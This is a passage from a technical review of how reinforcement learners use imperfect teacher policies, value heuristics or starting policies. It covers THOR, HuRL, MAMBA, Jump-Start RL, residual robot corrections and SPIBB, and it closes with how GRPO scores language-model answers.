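A learner can also go beyond one-step improvement by looking further ahead before it relies on the teacher's values. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, worked out how much this helps. Their method, THOR, uses an estimate of the teacher's values as a shaping potential and optimises the shaped reward over only k steps. The intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves the sum of k real rewards and one estimate of everything that comes later. With k = 1, THOR is the one-step greedy method of AggreVaTe, and with unlimited k it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

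Let ε be the largest gap between the estimates and the optimal values V*. Because of wrong-target bias, a gap remains even if the estimates match the teacher's values exactly. In the two-state task, it is 3.6. Sun and colleagues proved that the loss compared with the best policy can be at least on the order of the first quantity below for one-step greed, and is at most on the order of the second for k-step planning:

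$$\underbrace{\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon}_{\text{one-step greed}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\epsilon}_{k\text{-step planning}}$$

With γ = 0.9, the factor in front of ε is 9 for one-step greed, about 1.4 for k = 5 and about 0.5 for k = 10. These expressions leave out a factor of 2 that appears in the proofs for both cases. Including it makes the losses 18ε, about 2.9ε and about 1.1ε.

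Their example for the first result is a task in which each visit to a state costs either 0 or 1. From any state, one action leads to a cost-0 state and the other to a cost-1 state. The true future cost is 0 in a cost-0 state and 1 in a cost-1 state. Suppose the estimates are slightly above 0.5 for cost-0 states and slightly below 0.5 for cost-1 states. Each estimate is then off by just over 0.5, but their order is reversed, so a greedy learner always moves to a cost-1 state. It incurs a cost of 1 at every step after the first, for a total of 9.

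A learner that plans five steps ahead and then carries out the whole plan makes four good moves, because it counts those costs directly. It relies on the estimates only for the last move, and they lead it to a high-cost state. It incurs a cost of 1 every fifth step, for a total of about 1.4. With ten-step plans, the total is about 0.5.

The proof for k steps follows the same pattern. Wrong estimates at the end of a plan can make the learner's route look better than it is by ε and the optimal route look worse than it is by ε. This error of 2ε is discounted by γᵏ because it lies k steps away, and it can recur every k steps.

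The theorem assumes that a single fixed policy is best for the k-step problem in every state. This assumption fails in the example above, where the best last move differs from the earlier ones, so the learner must either carry out each plan in full or replan after every action. Replanning avoids every mistake in this particular task, but its general guarantee is weaker. Planning k − 1 steps reduces the error in the values to γᵏ⁻¹ε, and acting one-step greedily on those values can still lose on the order of γᵏε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying ε is 5.9 for k = 5 and 3.5 for k = 10.

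Sun and colleagues treat the difference between the two expressions as the amount by which planning improves on a one-step greedy policy, but this compares worst cases. In a given task, acting greedily on the teacher's values may already be optimal, in which case longer planning gains nothing.

In their 2018 experiments, the learner had only a value function trained on an expert's demonstrations and could not query the teacher. On four simulated tasks with continuous movements, such as hopping and swimming, it learned very little when it optimized only one step ahead. To perform well, it had to optimize over k steps, with k about 20% to 30% of the episode length. Even when k covered the whole episode, the algorithm did better with rewards shaped by the teacher's values than without them.

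### Why a teacher's return can mislead

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon gradually instead of cutting it off after k steps. Their method, HuRL, takes a heuristic h(s), a guess at how valuable each state is, which may come from a teacher, recorded data or an engineer. A number λ between 0 and 1 changes both the reward and the discount factor:

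$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big],\qquad\tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

This is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − λ after every step and giving a final reward of h for the state reached. The learner uses its own rewards for an average of two steps when λ = 0.5, and 20 steps when λ = 0.95, before the heuristic value is used. At λ = 1 the task is unchanged. The method raises λ during training, so the heuristic's influence fades.

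Potential-based shaping keeps the original discount factor, so the learner still has to work out consequences over the full horizon. HuRL shortens that horizon, but this can change which policy is best. In the two-state task, with the teacher's values as h, "continue" is worth 0.36 + 3.24λ. At λ = 0.5 this is 1.98, the same as in LOLS with equal odds. Below λ ≈ 0.2, "take" becomes the best action in the reshaped task, so a learner that solves it perfectly still gets 2.6 less than the best possible return in the original task.

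Cheng and colleagues prove that the loss of any policy is the sum of regret and bias. Regret comes from solving the reshaped task imperfectly. It is easier to reduce when λ is small because a short-horizon task needs fewer samples. Bias comes from solving a different task, and it vanishes at λ = 1. For a fixed number of interactions, the best λ usually lies between the extremes. If the heuristic h equals V*, there is no bias at any λ. Adding the same constant to h in every state changes neither regret nor bias, so only the differences in h between states matter.

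The bias also depends on whether the heuristic is improvable, which means that in every state some action leads to at least as much as h says the state is worth:

$$\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big]\Big)\;\ge\;h(s)$$

The exact values of any policy, however bad, meet this condition because the policy's own actions achieve those values. A heuristic of 5 for state S in the two-state task fails it because no action there leads to a value of 5, so the heuristic would attract the learner to S for a reward that doesn't exist.

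With an improvable heuristic, the only bias left comes from states on the best policy's route where h is below V*:

$$\text{Bias}\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Low values elsewhere do no harm, so Cheng and colleagues recommend building h from offline data with methods that deliberately underestimate the value of states the data do not cover. Unlike high initial values, which can help exploration and fade with experience, h is a fixed part of the reward, and only a larger λ reduces its influence.

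A chain of ten states illustrates the choice of heuristic. The agent starts in state 3 and can move left or right, and both ends of the chain are terminal. Moving left out of state 2 gives a reward of 0.1. Moving right out of state 4 gives a reward of −0.2, but with γ = 0.9 the best policy still always goes right. Halving the discount factor and using no heuristic produced a short-sighted policy. Two heuristics were then compared at λ = 0.5: the values of this policy and those of a policy that moves at random.

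The learner found the best policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted policy's, even though the random policy earns less from state 3. The random policy sometimes reaches the right-hand side by luck, so its values follow the same trend as V*. The short-sighted policy heads for the nearby reward and is worth 0.1 in state 2, 0.09 in state 3 and 0.081 in state 4, so its values fall in the direction the learner should go.

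A teacher's return is therefore a poor measure of how useful its values are to the learner. The values only need to rank the next states in the right order. The 2015 experiments on LOLS include an extreme case, in which the learner labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. If the loss is the number of wrong labels, a terrible reference is as useful as a perfect one, because it makes the same number of mistakes on the rest of the sentence whatever label the learner gives the current word. Those mistakes cancel when the learner compares labels.

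The differences in value between actions also have to be large enough to measure. In the 20-step combination lock described earlier, a random policy's exact values are positive for every correct action and zero for every wrong one, so acting greedily on them would open the lock on the first try. But the values of the two actions at the first step differ by only about 1/500,000, so a learner would need roughly 500,000 episodes to detect the difference.

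In 2021 tests on simulated robots, HuRL learned much faster than soft actor-critic alone on a sparse-reward reaching task, using a heuristic based on the distance to the goal. For four movement tasks, Cheng and colleagues fitted the heuristic h to the returns in data from several policies of different quality. HuRL again learned faster, though the gain was small on one task, and on another it may have settled on a worse solution. Ordinary shaping with the same heuristic did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest that h is less sensitive than cloning to mixed data because it depends only on states, so it matters little that the recorded policies chose different actions in the same states.

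### Several flawed teachers

An engineer may have a few hand-written controllers or old agents to use as teachers, each good at something different. Suppose one always brings the robot arm to the block but lifts the block only half the time, and another reaches the block only half the time but always lifts it once there. Each succeeds in 50% of attempts, but using the first to reach and the second to lift would succeed every time. Choosing the teacher with the highest return rules out this combination, and a fixed random mixture of teachers can be bad if even one of them is bad.

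Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, propose comparing the teachers in each state separately. With V^k for the value of teacher k, they define

$$f^{\max}(s)=\max_k V^k(s)$$

A simple way to use this is max-following, which takes the action that the highest-valued teacher would take in the current state. The resulting policy is at least as good as every teacher in every state, by the same policy improvement argument. If teacher k is best in the current state, its value equals the next reward plus its own discounted value in the next state, and f^max in the next state is at least as high as teacher k's value there.

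In the example, f^max is 0.5 while the gripper is far off course, because the first teacher can still recover. It is 1 once the gripper is above the block, where the second teacher takes over.

If one teacher is best in every state, max-following copies that teacher, although acting greedily for one step would improve on it. Cheng and colleagues therefore choose the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus f^max at the next state. With a single teacher, this is the ordinary greedy policy. They construct some tasks in which this rule does better than max-following and others in which it does worse. Both outcomes are possible because f^max is calculated as if one teacher will finish the episode, while both rules can switch again later.

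The MAMBA algorithm estimates the teachers' values from experience. In each round, the learner acts until a random time step, and then a randomly chosen teacher finishes the episode to provide data for that teacher's value network. The learner then updates its policy using full episodes of its own. The parameter λ sets where this update falls between one-step improvement on f^max (λ = 0) and ordinary reinforcement learning (λ = 1).

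Cheng and colleagues tested partly trained networks as teachers on four simulated control tasks in 2020. On the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, the teachers' scores ranged from 9 to 87. With a single teacher on this task, λ = 0 improved faster than plain reinforcement learning and clearly beat the teacher, but did not reach the optimum. A λ of 0.9 did better, and 0.5 did worst. On the other three tasks, adding weaker teachers to the best one improved learning, though by less on the more complex robots. Each extra teacher needs its own value network, but the total number of training episodes stays the same. They also note that teachers need some meaningful skill, since a uniformly random one gives too little information.

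*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) returns to plain max-following because it is easier to learn with a guarantee. Its algorithm, MaxIteration, builds the policy one time step at a time. For step h, it runs the policy built so far for h steps, runs each teacher from there to the end, and fits a value estimate for each teacher to the results. At that step, the new policy follows the teacher with the highest estimate. With 5 teachers and 100 steps, this takes on the order of 500 fits, each an ordinary prediction problem.

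The learned policy is nearly as good as a max-following policy that may choose wrongly between teachers of similar value, and even the worst such policy provably competes with the best single teacher. The theorem requires very accurate estimates, with an allowed error that shrinks with the fourth power of the episode length. On simulated robot-arm tasks, a simplified version of the method always did at least as well as the teachers and in several cases much better.

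Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz (2025), in *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a higher standard, the best possible rule for choosing a teacher in each state. Max-following is one such rule, so the best one is at least as good. Their learner keeps a weight for every teacher in every state and updates the weights from estimated advantages. In one version, the weight of teacher k after t rounds is proportional to

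$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{h<t}\tilde A_h(s,k)\Big)$$

where Ã_h(s, k) estimates how much better it is to follow teacher k for one step in state s than to follow the mixture of round h. With η = 1, a teacher whose total is ahead by 2 gets about seven times the weight. These advantages refer to the learner's current mixture, so they keep up as it improves, which a teacher's own fixed values do not.

Over T rounds with K teachers, the average shortfall is at most on the order of

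$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{T}}$$

Here ε is the systematic error of the advantage estimates. With γ = 0.9 and three teachers, the second term is about 1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.1 after a million, on a scale where the highest possible return is 10. The first term does not shrink with more rounds, so an ε of 0.01 leaves a possible shortfall of 0.1 until the estimates improve. In simulations of matching problems, including organ exchange between donors and patients, the learned combination of rules was more efficient than any single rule, and learning it was faster than standard reinforcement learning.

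MaxIteration and the weighted mixture can only choose among the teachers' own suggestions. If no teacher ever grips the block from the side, the learner won't either. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023), a successor to MAMBA, addresses this by adding the learner's own policy to the set of teachers, so the learner can keep improving on itself where all the other teachers are poor. Because MAMBA needs many samples, the method also actively chooses which teacher to try in a state, an idea from an earlier successor called MAPS.

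A learner with a single sub-optimal expert can also learn how long to rely on it. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner and the expert take turns controlling each episode, and training adjusts the expert's share of control together with the policy. As the learner improved, the expert's share fell to zero, and the learner ended up outperforming the expert. It also needed less experience than learners with no expert or with other forms of guidance.

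## How can a flawed policy guide learning without being copied?

Uchendu and colleagues released Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (JSRL) in 2022 and published it in 2023. As in *Adaptive Expert Guidance*, the learner shares each episode with another policy, but in JSRL the starting policy always goes first. JSRL uses the starting policy only to reach useful states, and the learner doesn't have to imitate its actions or inherit its value estimates.

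### Letting the starting policy go first

In an episode of H steps, the starting policy acts for the first h steps and the learner acts for the remaining H − h. At first, h is about the number of steps the starting policy needs on average to solve the task, so the learner acts only near the end, close to the reward. The learner trains on the collected data with an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning. The researchers test the two policies together at regular intervals. When the combined score passes a threshold, h shrinks by a fixed amount and the learner handles more of the episode, until it acts alone at h = 0.

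In practice, h shrinks once the recent average score comes within some tolerance of the best previous average. Uchendu and colleagues compared tolerances of 0%, 5% and 15% in one maze, with a single run per setting. Final scores averaged about 70 for the two smaller tolerances and 54 for the largest. They attribute the lower score to moving on before the learner had mastered the current stage.

In the two-state task from earlier, the starting policy reaches M in only 5% of episodes. With h = 1, the starting policy chooses the action in S and the learner chooses the action in M. An untrained learner picks "go" half the time, so it gets the reward of 4 about once in 40 episodes, compared with once in 200 for the starting policy. Once the learner prefers "go", h drops to 0 and it also chooses the action in S, where "continue" now leads to a state with a learned value of 4. JSRL never uses the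 starting policy's own value for M, 0.4, so it avoids wrong-target bias.

### What the guarantee requires

An unaided ε-greedy learner needs about 2ᴴ episodes to open a combination lock with H steps, and the roll-in reduces that number.

Now suppose a starting policy picks the right action 90% of the time. It opens the 20-step lock in 12% of episodes, because it can't recover from a wrong action. With h = 19, it reaches the last step in 13.5% of episodes and leaves that step to the learner, so even an untrained learner opens the lock about once in 15 episodes. When the learner knows the last action, h drops to 18 and the learner has one more action to find.

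The guarantee depends on the coverage constant C, which is 1/0.135, or about 7.4, for this lock. If the starting policy acted at random, C would be over 500,000 and the guarantee would be too weak to be useful. C measures coverage of states, not actions, which makes little difference in a lock because only the right actions lead to the right states. The distinction matters more when many movements end in the same place, as when a robot arm approaches a block.

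After T training episodes, the learned policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)\big]\;\le\;C\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}f\big(T/H,\;H-h\big)$$

Here f(n, R) is the average loss of a simple learner after n tries at a one-step problem with rewards up to R. The proof treats every step as such a problem. When the learner trains on step h, its choices for later steps are already fixed, so the "reward" for an action is the total reward that follows it. The learner practises in states that the starting policy reaches, and the best policy may visit those states up to C times as often, so C multiplies the loss.

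With S states, A actions and ε-greedy exploration, the bound becomes

$$C\,H^{7/3}\Big(\frac{SA}{T}\Big)^{1/3}$$

For a fixed loss, the number of episodes therefore grows with C³ and H⁷. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by 128, whereas going from a 20-step lock to a 40-step one multiplies an unaided learner's search by about a million. The theorem covers a simplified version of JSRL that trains one step at a time for a fixed number of episodes. Uchendu and colleagues ran a version that updates all the later steps together by Q-learning, and they leave its analysis to future work.

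### How much data the starting policy came from

The benefit in their experiments depended strongly on the amount of data behind the starting policy. In one simulated task, a robot arm with a camera had to lift any object from a bin. The starting policy was a clone of successful demonstrations, and the learner used QT-Opt, a form of Q-learning for grasping. QT-Opt alone began with the same demonstrations in its replay buffer. AW-Opt is a rival method that trains on the demonstrations and then continues online. The numbers are success rates:

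| Demonstrations | Clone | QT-Opt alone | AW-Opt | QT-Opt with JSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 20,000 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

A clone that succeeded only 19% of the time was enough to raise the learner's success rate from 0.00 to 0.91, but with 200 demonstrations the other methods did just as well. When the arm had to pick up one particular object, JSRL reached 0.54 from 20 demonstrations, starting from a clone that succeeded 5% of the time, while AW-Opt reached 0.44 and QT-Opt alone reached 0.29.

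Results in simulated mazes, where a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, followed a similar pattern. The starting policy was trained with IQL, an offline method, and JSRL was compared with plain IQL continued online. In a medium-sized maze with 1,000 recorded transitions, both scored 0 because the starting policy never reached a useful part of the maze. With 100,000 transitions, JSRL scored 87 and plain IQL 33. With a million, JSRL scored 91 and plain IQL 93. JSRL also did worse than plain IQL when a robot hand had to open a door, scoring 29 against 50 with 100,000 transitions. When the hand had to move a ball, neither method did well with any amount of data.

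Uchendu and colleagues also tested whether the learner should copy the starting policy's networks or begin with fresh ones. In the medium maze with 100,000 transitions, fresh networks scored 87 and copied ones 22. In a large maze with a million transitions, copied networks scored 72 and fresh ones 63. A mediocre policy was therefore much more useful as a guide than as a source of initial weights, which were worth keeping only when data were plentiful.

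In another variant, h takes a random value each episode instead of shrinking on a schedule. In the grasping tasks, this variant learned more slowly at first but ended at about the same level. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that the states the starting policy reaches matter more than their order. But the order seemed to matter in the medium maze with 100,000 transitions, where random values scored only 56.

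The starting policy can come from a different task. One policy succeeded 90% of the time at grasping any object but picked up the requested one only 5% of the time, by luck. It was a slightly worse guide for learning to grasp the requested object than a behavior-cloned policy trained for that task, but learning with either guide worked much better than QT-Opt alone.

Uchendu and colleagues warn that a harmful starting policy can make learning slower than random exploration. Their example is a policy trained to stand still in a small maze. The agent goes nowhere for the first h steps of every episode, so until h shrinks, the learner can explore only in the remaining steps. They also note that the learner can pick up the starting policy's biases. For example, if a maze has two routes and the starting policy always takes the longer one, the learner practises only on that route. Once it acts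 alone, it can find the shorter route only through its own exploration. JSRL therefore sets no fixed limit on performance, but it can leave the learner on a sub-optimal route.

### Landing a rocket from a controller that usually crashes

The schedule causes another problem for on-policy learners because they keep no old data. When h shrinks, their episodes suddenly begin in states they have never seen. Jiang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this can wipe out what the policy has learned. Choosing h at random from a fixed range avoids the sudden change, but then many episodes begin partway through the task throughout training.

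Their solution combines the two. In every episode, h is a random number between zero and an upper limit. The limit falls by 1/1,500 of its initial value after each training round in which at least 30% of episodes succeed, until it reaches zero. The starting states therefore shift slowly, and by the end the learner practises only the real task.

The test used a detailed simulation of a rocket that starts about 2 km up, falling at roughly 300 metres per second. It must land within 5 metres of the target, nearly upright and with a vertical speed of at most 1 metre per second, in wind that the controller cannot measure. The existing controller, which followed reference trajectories, succeeded in 8% of attempts. A long roll-in therefore often leaves the learner with a rocket that can no longer land successfully, while a short one leaves it a hard search. Choosing the roll-in length h at random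 gives the learner a mix of long and short roll-ins.

With PPO as the learning algorithm, the method reached a high success rate in all three runs. PPO alone didn't learn to land, and rewarding PPO for tracking the controller's trajectories also worked poorly. JSRL with a random h from a fixed range at first improved about as fast as the method, then stalled. Jiang and colleagues did not run the original schedule because they considered it incompatible with on-policy learning, so they have no experimental evidence against it.

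They then used the trained policy as the starting policy for a second round, which also penalised jerky controls. The final policy landed successfully in 97% of a million simulated attempts. It also ran fast enough on a small onboard computer connected to a simulator, but they did not fly a rocket with it. Some of the gain came from other changes, such as partial reward for near misses and ending an episode as soon as the rocket was too low to brake in time.

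### A rule-based driver on the highway

A starting policy can guide the learner without the two acting in the same episode. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used a simple overtaking controller as the guide, through a KL penalty and recorded driving.

In the simulation, a car is stuck behind two slow vehicles. To escape, it has to slow down, drop back, change lanes and then overtake. The reward depends mostly on speed. Driving at the ideal 15 metres per second earns a speed reward of 1 per step, trailing at 10 earns 0.13, and slowing down further earns even less. The learner makes two decisions per second and uses a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward five seconds away counts for only 11% of its size. The learner can therefore easily settle for following the slow vehicles.

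The controller chooses a target speed below that of both slow vehicles and changes lanes once there is a safe gap. It escapes every time but drives cautiously. Because it picks a single action at each step, the KL penalty would rule out all the others, so Zhang and colleagues gave the chosen action a probability of 90% and each of the other eight 1.25%.

The penalty's initial weight is 2. At that weight, the penalty is about 0.2 per step for always doing what the controller does and about 8.8 for always doing something else. The larger penalty far exceeds any reward the car could earn. The weight is tied to the coefficient that soft actor-critic (SAC) uses to encourage varied actions. That coefficient changes during training, and Zhang and colleagues intend the penalty to relax over time.

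The recorded driving consists of 200 episodes by the controller. At first, 60% of the training data come from these recordings, and the share falls to zero over the first 1,000 episodes. SAC updates towards its own next action, so it can learn from the controller's driving without learning the controller's values. The test results were:

| Method | Escaped | Reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
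| SAC alone | 0% | 21.3 | 0% |
| SAC with the KL penalty | 0% | 26.8 | 0% |
| SAC with the recordings | 100% | 36.7 | 5% |
| SAC with both | 100% | 44.9 | 0% |
| Controller | 100% | 24.7 | 0% |

With both forms of guidance, the learner earned about 1.8 times as much reward as its teacher. CQL and the imitation method GAIL trained on recordings in which every episode ended in escape, but neither escaped in the tests.

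Zhang and colleagues write that the penalty alone led to slower learning and worse performance than plain SAC, but in their test table the learner with only the penalty earned a higher reward, 26.8 against 21.3, and travelled farther. Its failure to escape is also surprising, because the penalty pushes it towards a controller that always escapes. They suggest that the penalty limited exploration, but it may also have faded before the learner mastered the manoeuvre. The training and test settings were identical, with the slow vehicles starting in nearly the same positions each time, so the study doesn't show how the learner would cope with other traffic.

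### Demonstrations with a margin and a filter

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of favouring the recorded actions. One is a margin loss, which pushes the critic to rate the recorded action a_E above all others by a fixed amount:

$$J_E(Q)=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin ℓ is 0 for the recorded action and 1 for any other. If the estimated value is 2 for the recorded action and 1.5 for the best alternative, the loss is 0.5, and training widens the gap until it reaches 1. This counteracts the critic's unreliable value estimates for actions missing from the data by keeping them below the estimate for the recorded action.

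But the margin loss also applies when the recorded action is bad. If the alternative has a correct estimate of 4, the loss is 3, and training pushes the estimates towards ranking the recorded action above the better one. The learner can't do better than the teacher in such states while this loss outweighs the ordinary updates.

A filter is meant to remove this ceiling. As Zhang and colleagues define it, the filter applies the loss only if the critic's estimate for the recorded action is at least as high as its estimate for every other action. If the recorded action's estimate is 2 and another action's is 4, the loss is switched off. The loss can therefore protect the recorded action's lead, but it can't directly raise a good action from second place. An inaccurate critic could switch off the loss on demonstrations that would have corrected it.

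The other approach adds 2 to the reward of every recorded action, which raises the action's estimated value regardless of how the critic ranks it. It outperformed the margin loss with the filter on every measure during training, and the results in the table use it. The bonus could add up to 10 in value over a long run of recorded actions, while an unmodified policy can earn at most about 5. Unlike potential-based shaping, the bonus can change which policy is best, but this distortion should fade here because the recordings drop out of training after 1,000 episodes.

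### Learning only a correction

The learners that Ma and colleagues studied, which add a correction to a frozen starting policy's actions, are an example of residual learning:

$$a_t=a_t^{\text{base}}+a_t^{\text{res}}$$

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) traces the idea to 1988, when engineers added a learned correction to a fixed controller. The correction often starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly like the starting policy. Many versions also limit the size of the correction, as EXPO does with its edits. The critic estimates the value of the corrected action, assuming later actions are corrected too, so it does not learn the starting policy's values. The starting policy's network is frozen, so it cannot forget its skill.

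In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025), Ankile, Jiang and colleagues trained corrections directly on a humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. The starting policy outputs a long sequence of actions at once, totaling 870 numbers. Reinforcement learning would struggle with so many, so the second network corrects only the 29 numbers for the current step. The only reward is 1 for success.

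The starting policy for picking up a small woolly ball came from about 1,000 demonstrations and succeeded in 14% of attempts. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot time, the combined policy succeeded in 64%. In a harder task, passing a package from one hand to the other, the success rate rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts. The researchers compared the old and new policies from identical starting positions without knowing which was which. A person still had to reset the scene and judge the result after each attempt.

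Ankile and colleagues found that policies trained without a frozen base became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. Freezing the base also limits what the policy can learn, and they say that their method cannot discover fundamentally different strategies.

*Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) reports some new behaviour despite this ceiling. One robot learned to nudge a cube into a better orientation before grasping it, which no demonstration had shown. Another kept pressing on a drawer where the starting policy would have lifted its gripper too early.

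Small corrections can have this effect because they can add up over a movement. Suppose the gripper has to land within 1 cm of the block's centre, the starting policy lands 2 cm off, and each correction can be at most 5 mm. One correction is not enough. But if the actions are relative movements, ten 5 mm corrections in the same direction add up to 5 cm, unless the starting policy's later actions cancel them. Gripping the block from the other side may still be out of reach.

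Corrections can also ruin a good policy. In *Res-HIL* (2026), Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues applied the method of Ankile and colleagues to five tasks with a real robot arm, such as inserting a peg and routing a cable around an obstacle. After training, it succeeded in 4% of attempts on one task and 0% on the other four. A policy cloned from the same number of demonstrations, 100, succeeded in 60% to 92% of attempts without any correction. Training lasted at most 45 minutes, and the method's inventors might have tuned it better, but the result shows that performance can fall even when the starting policy is frozen.

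Their own method also has a person take over by remote control when the robot is about to fail. The difference between the person's action and the starting policy's action becomes a training target for the correction, and the three actions before the takeover receive a small penalty. With 20 demonstrations, success on the cable task rose from 46% to 88% with two cameras and from 70% to 100% with three.

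They removed one part at a time on the easiest task to find out which parts mattered. Without the zero start, training took 16 minutes instead of 8 but still reached 100% success. Without the human actions as training targets, success reached only 20% in 30 minutes. On this task, the human training targets therefore mattered much more than the zero start.

Iavorskaia and colleagues also compared the corrected policy with HIL-SERL, which uses human help to train a whole policy instead of a correction. HIL-SERL never completed the cable tasks. On a third task, fitting a lid into a vent, the corrected policy stayed close to the pace of its starting policy, needing 6.0 seconds per success compared with 6.8. HIL-SERL needed only 2.0 seconds, but some of its attempts broke the rules by pushing the lid straight through.

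Training the correction in simulation removes most of the need to practise on a real robot. In *VLaRL* (2026), Saito, Kim and colleagues did this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They scaled the correction by 0.1 and never trained it on the real robot. They tested four tasks with two models, and the real robot's success rate rose in all eight combinations. With one model, it rose from 67.5% to 100% for pressing a button and from 22.5% to 50% for pushing a block.

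The correction network takes its input from the model's internal representation of the scene, which differs between simulated and real images. Saito and colleagues therefore trained a "mapper" that makes the simulated representation resemble the real one. Without the mapper, the corrected model failed all 40 attempts at pushing a block, while the uncorrected model succeeded 22.5% of the time. So even a correction scaled to a tenth can make a policy worse if it has learned from the wrong inputs.

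The corrections raised success at pushing unfamiliar shapes from 40% to 57.5%. For stacking unfamiliar cups, the increase from 22 to 25 successes in 40 attempts could easily be chance. In an earlier test, *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) also moved corrected policies from simulation to a real robot without retraining. The corrected policies kept nearly all their performance while the uncorrected ones did poorly, though each policy had only ten attempts.

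### Keeping to the starting policy where data are thin

Everything so far assumes that the learner can try out its changes. In farming or medicine, it may take years to see whether a new policy works, so a learner may have only a fixed dataset and the policy that produced it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces SPIBB, a method that lets the learner depart from that policy only where it has enough data. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the learner takes that action with the same probability as the starting policy. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among the rest.

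Suppose the starting policy of the two-state task has produced 1,000 episodes, which on average contain "continue" 50 times, "stop" 45 times and "go" 5 times. With N = 10, "go" is too rare, so the learner keeps the starting policy's 10% probability of choosing it. M is then still worth 0.4, and the learner always chooses "take", for a return of 1 compared with the starting policy's 0.97. With N = 5, the five records of "go" are enough, so the learner always chooses it in M and earns 3.6.

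The method can also work with a neural network, by changing the Bellman target. For a transition to state s′, let B be the set of rare actions there, π₀ the starting policy, and p the total probability that π₀ gives to those actions. The target is

$$r+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a'\in B}\pi_0(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')+(1-p)\max_{a'\notin B}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The critic's estimate for a rare action is therefore weighted by the starting policy's probability of taking that action, so one large overestimate cannot dominate the policy. However, wrong-target bias remains wherever data are scarce. If every action in a state is rare, the target there is the starting policy's own value.

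Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the starting policy's by at most

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2\,|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

minus the improvement that the learner estimates from the data. V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The formula is very cautious. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, a largest return of 1 and δ = 0.05, limiting the first term to 0.1 takes about 33 million records of each action in each state.

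Much smaller thresholds worked in experiments. On a 5-by-5 grid with those dimensions, the starting policy scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The researchers repeated the test 100,000 times with new datasets and averaged the worst 1% of runs. An ordinary offline learner improved on the starting policy on average but sometimes produced very bad policies, even with large datasets, because it relied on value estimates for actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe and came close to the best score when it had plenty of data.

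How much SPIBB's caution hurts performance depends on the starting policy. In randomly generated tasks with 50 states, when the starting policy was barely better than random, the ordinary learner was safe and outperformed SPIBB, which was too cautious with small datasets. When the starting policy was close to optimal, only SPIBB avoided bad results in the worst 1% of runs. In a simulated helicopter task with a neural network, plain DQN performed worse than the starting policy on average, while SPIBB improved on it.

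The data limit how much the learner can improve. If the starting policy never takes an action, that action has a count of zero however large the dataset grows, so the learner never takes it either. A variant lets the learner take rare actions less often than the starting policy does, but never more often. It usually did better in the experiments, but it has no safety guarantee. With either version, the learner cannot adopt an action its starting policy never tried until someone collects new data.

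## What changes when the starting policy is a language model?

Language models have a softer version of SPIBB's limit. A model can in principle produce any text, but training with rewards only strengthens answers the model actually produces, and some good answers are so improbable that they never appear during training.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The reward usually arrives at the end. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random policy would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so training always starts from a network that has learned to predict human-written text. Developers often fine-tune this network on example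 answers before reinforcement learning, which amounts to behaviour cloning.

### Scoring answers against each other

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm for this training, has no learned critic. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers, often eight. An answer with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ_r its standard deviation, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65. The update makes every token of a right answer more likely and every token of a wrong answer less likely, including any good steps the wrong answer contains.

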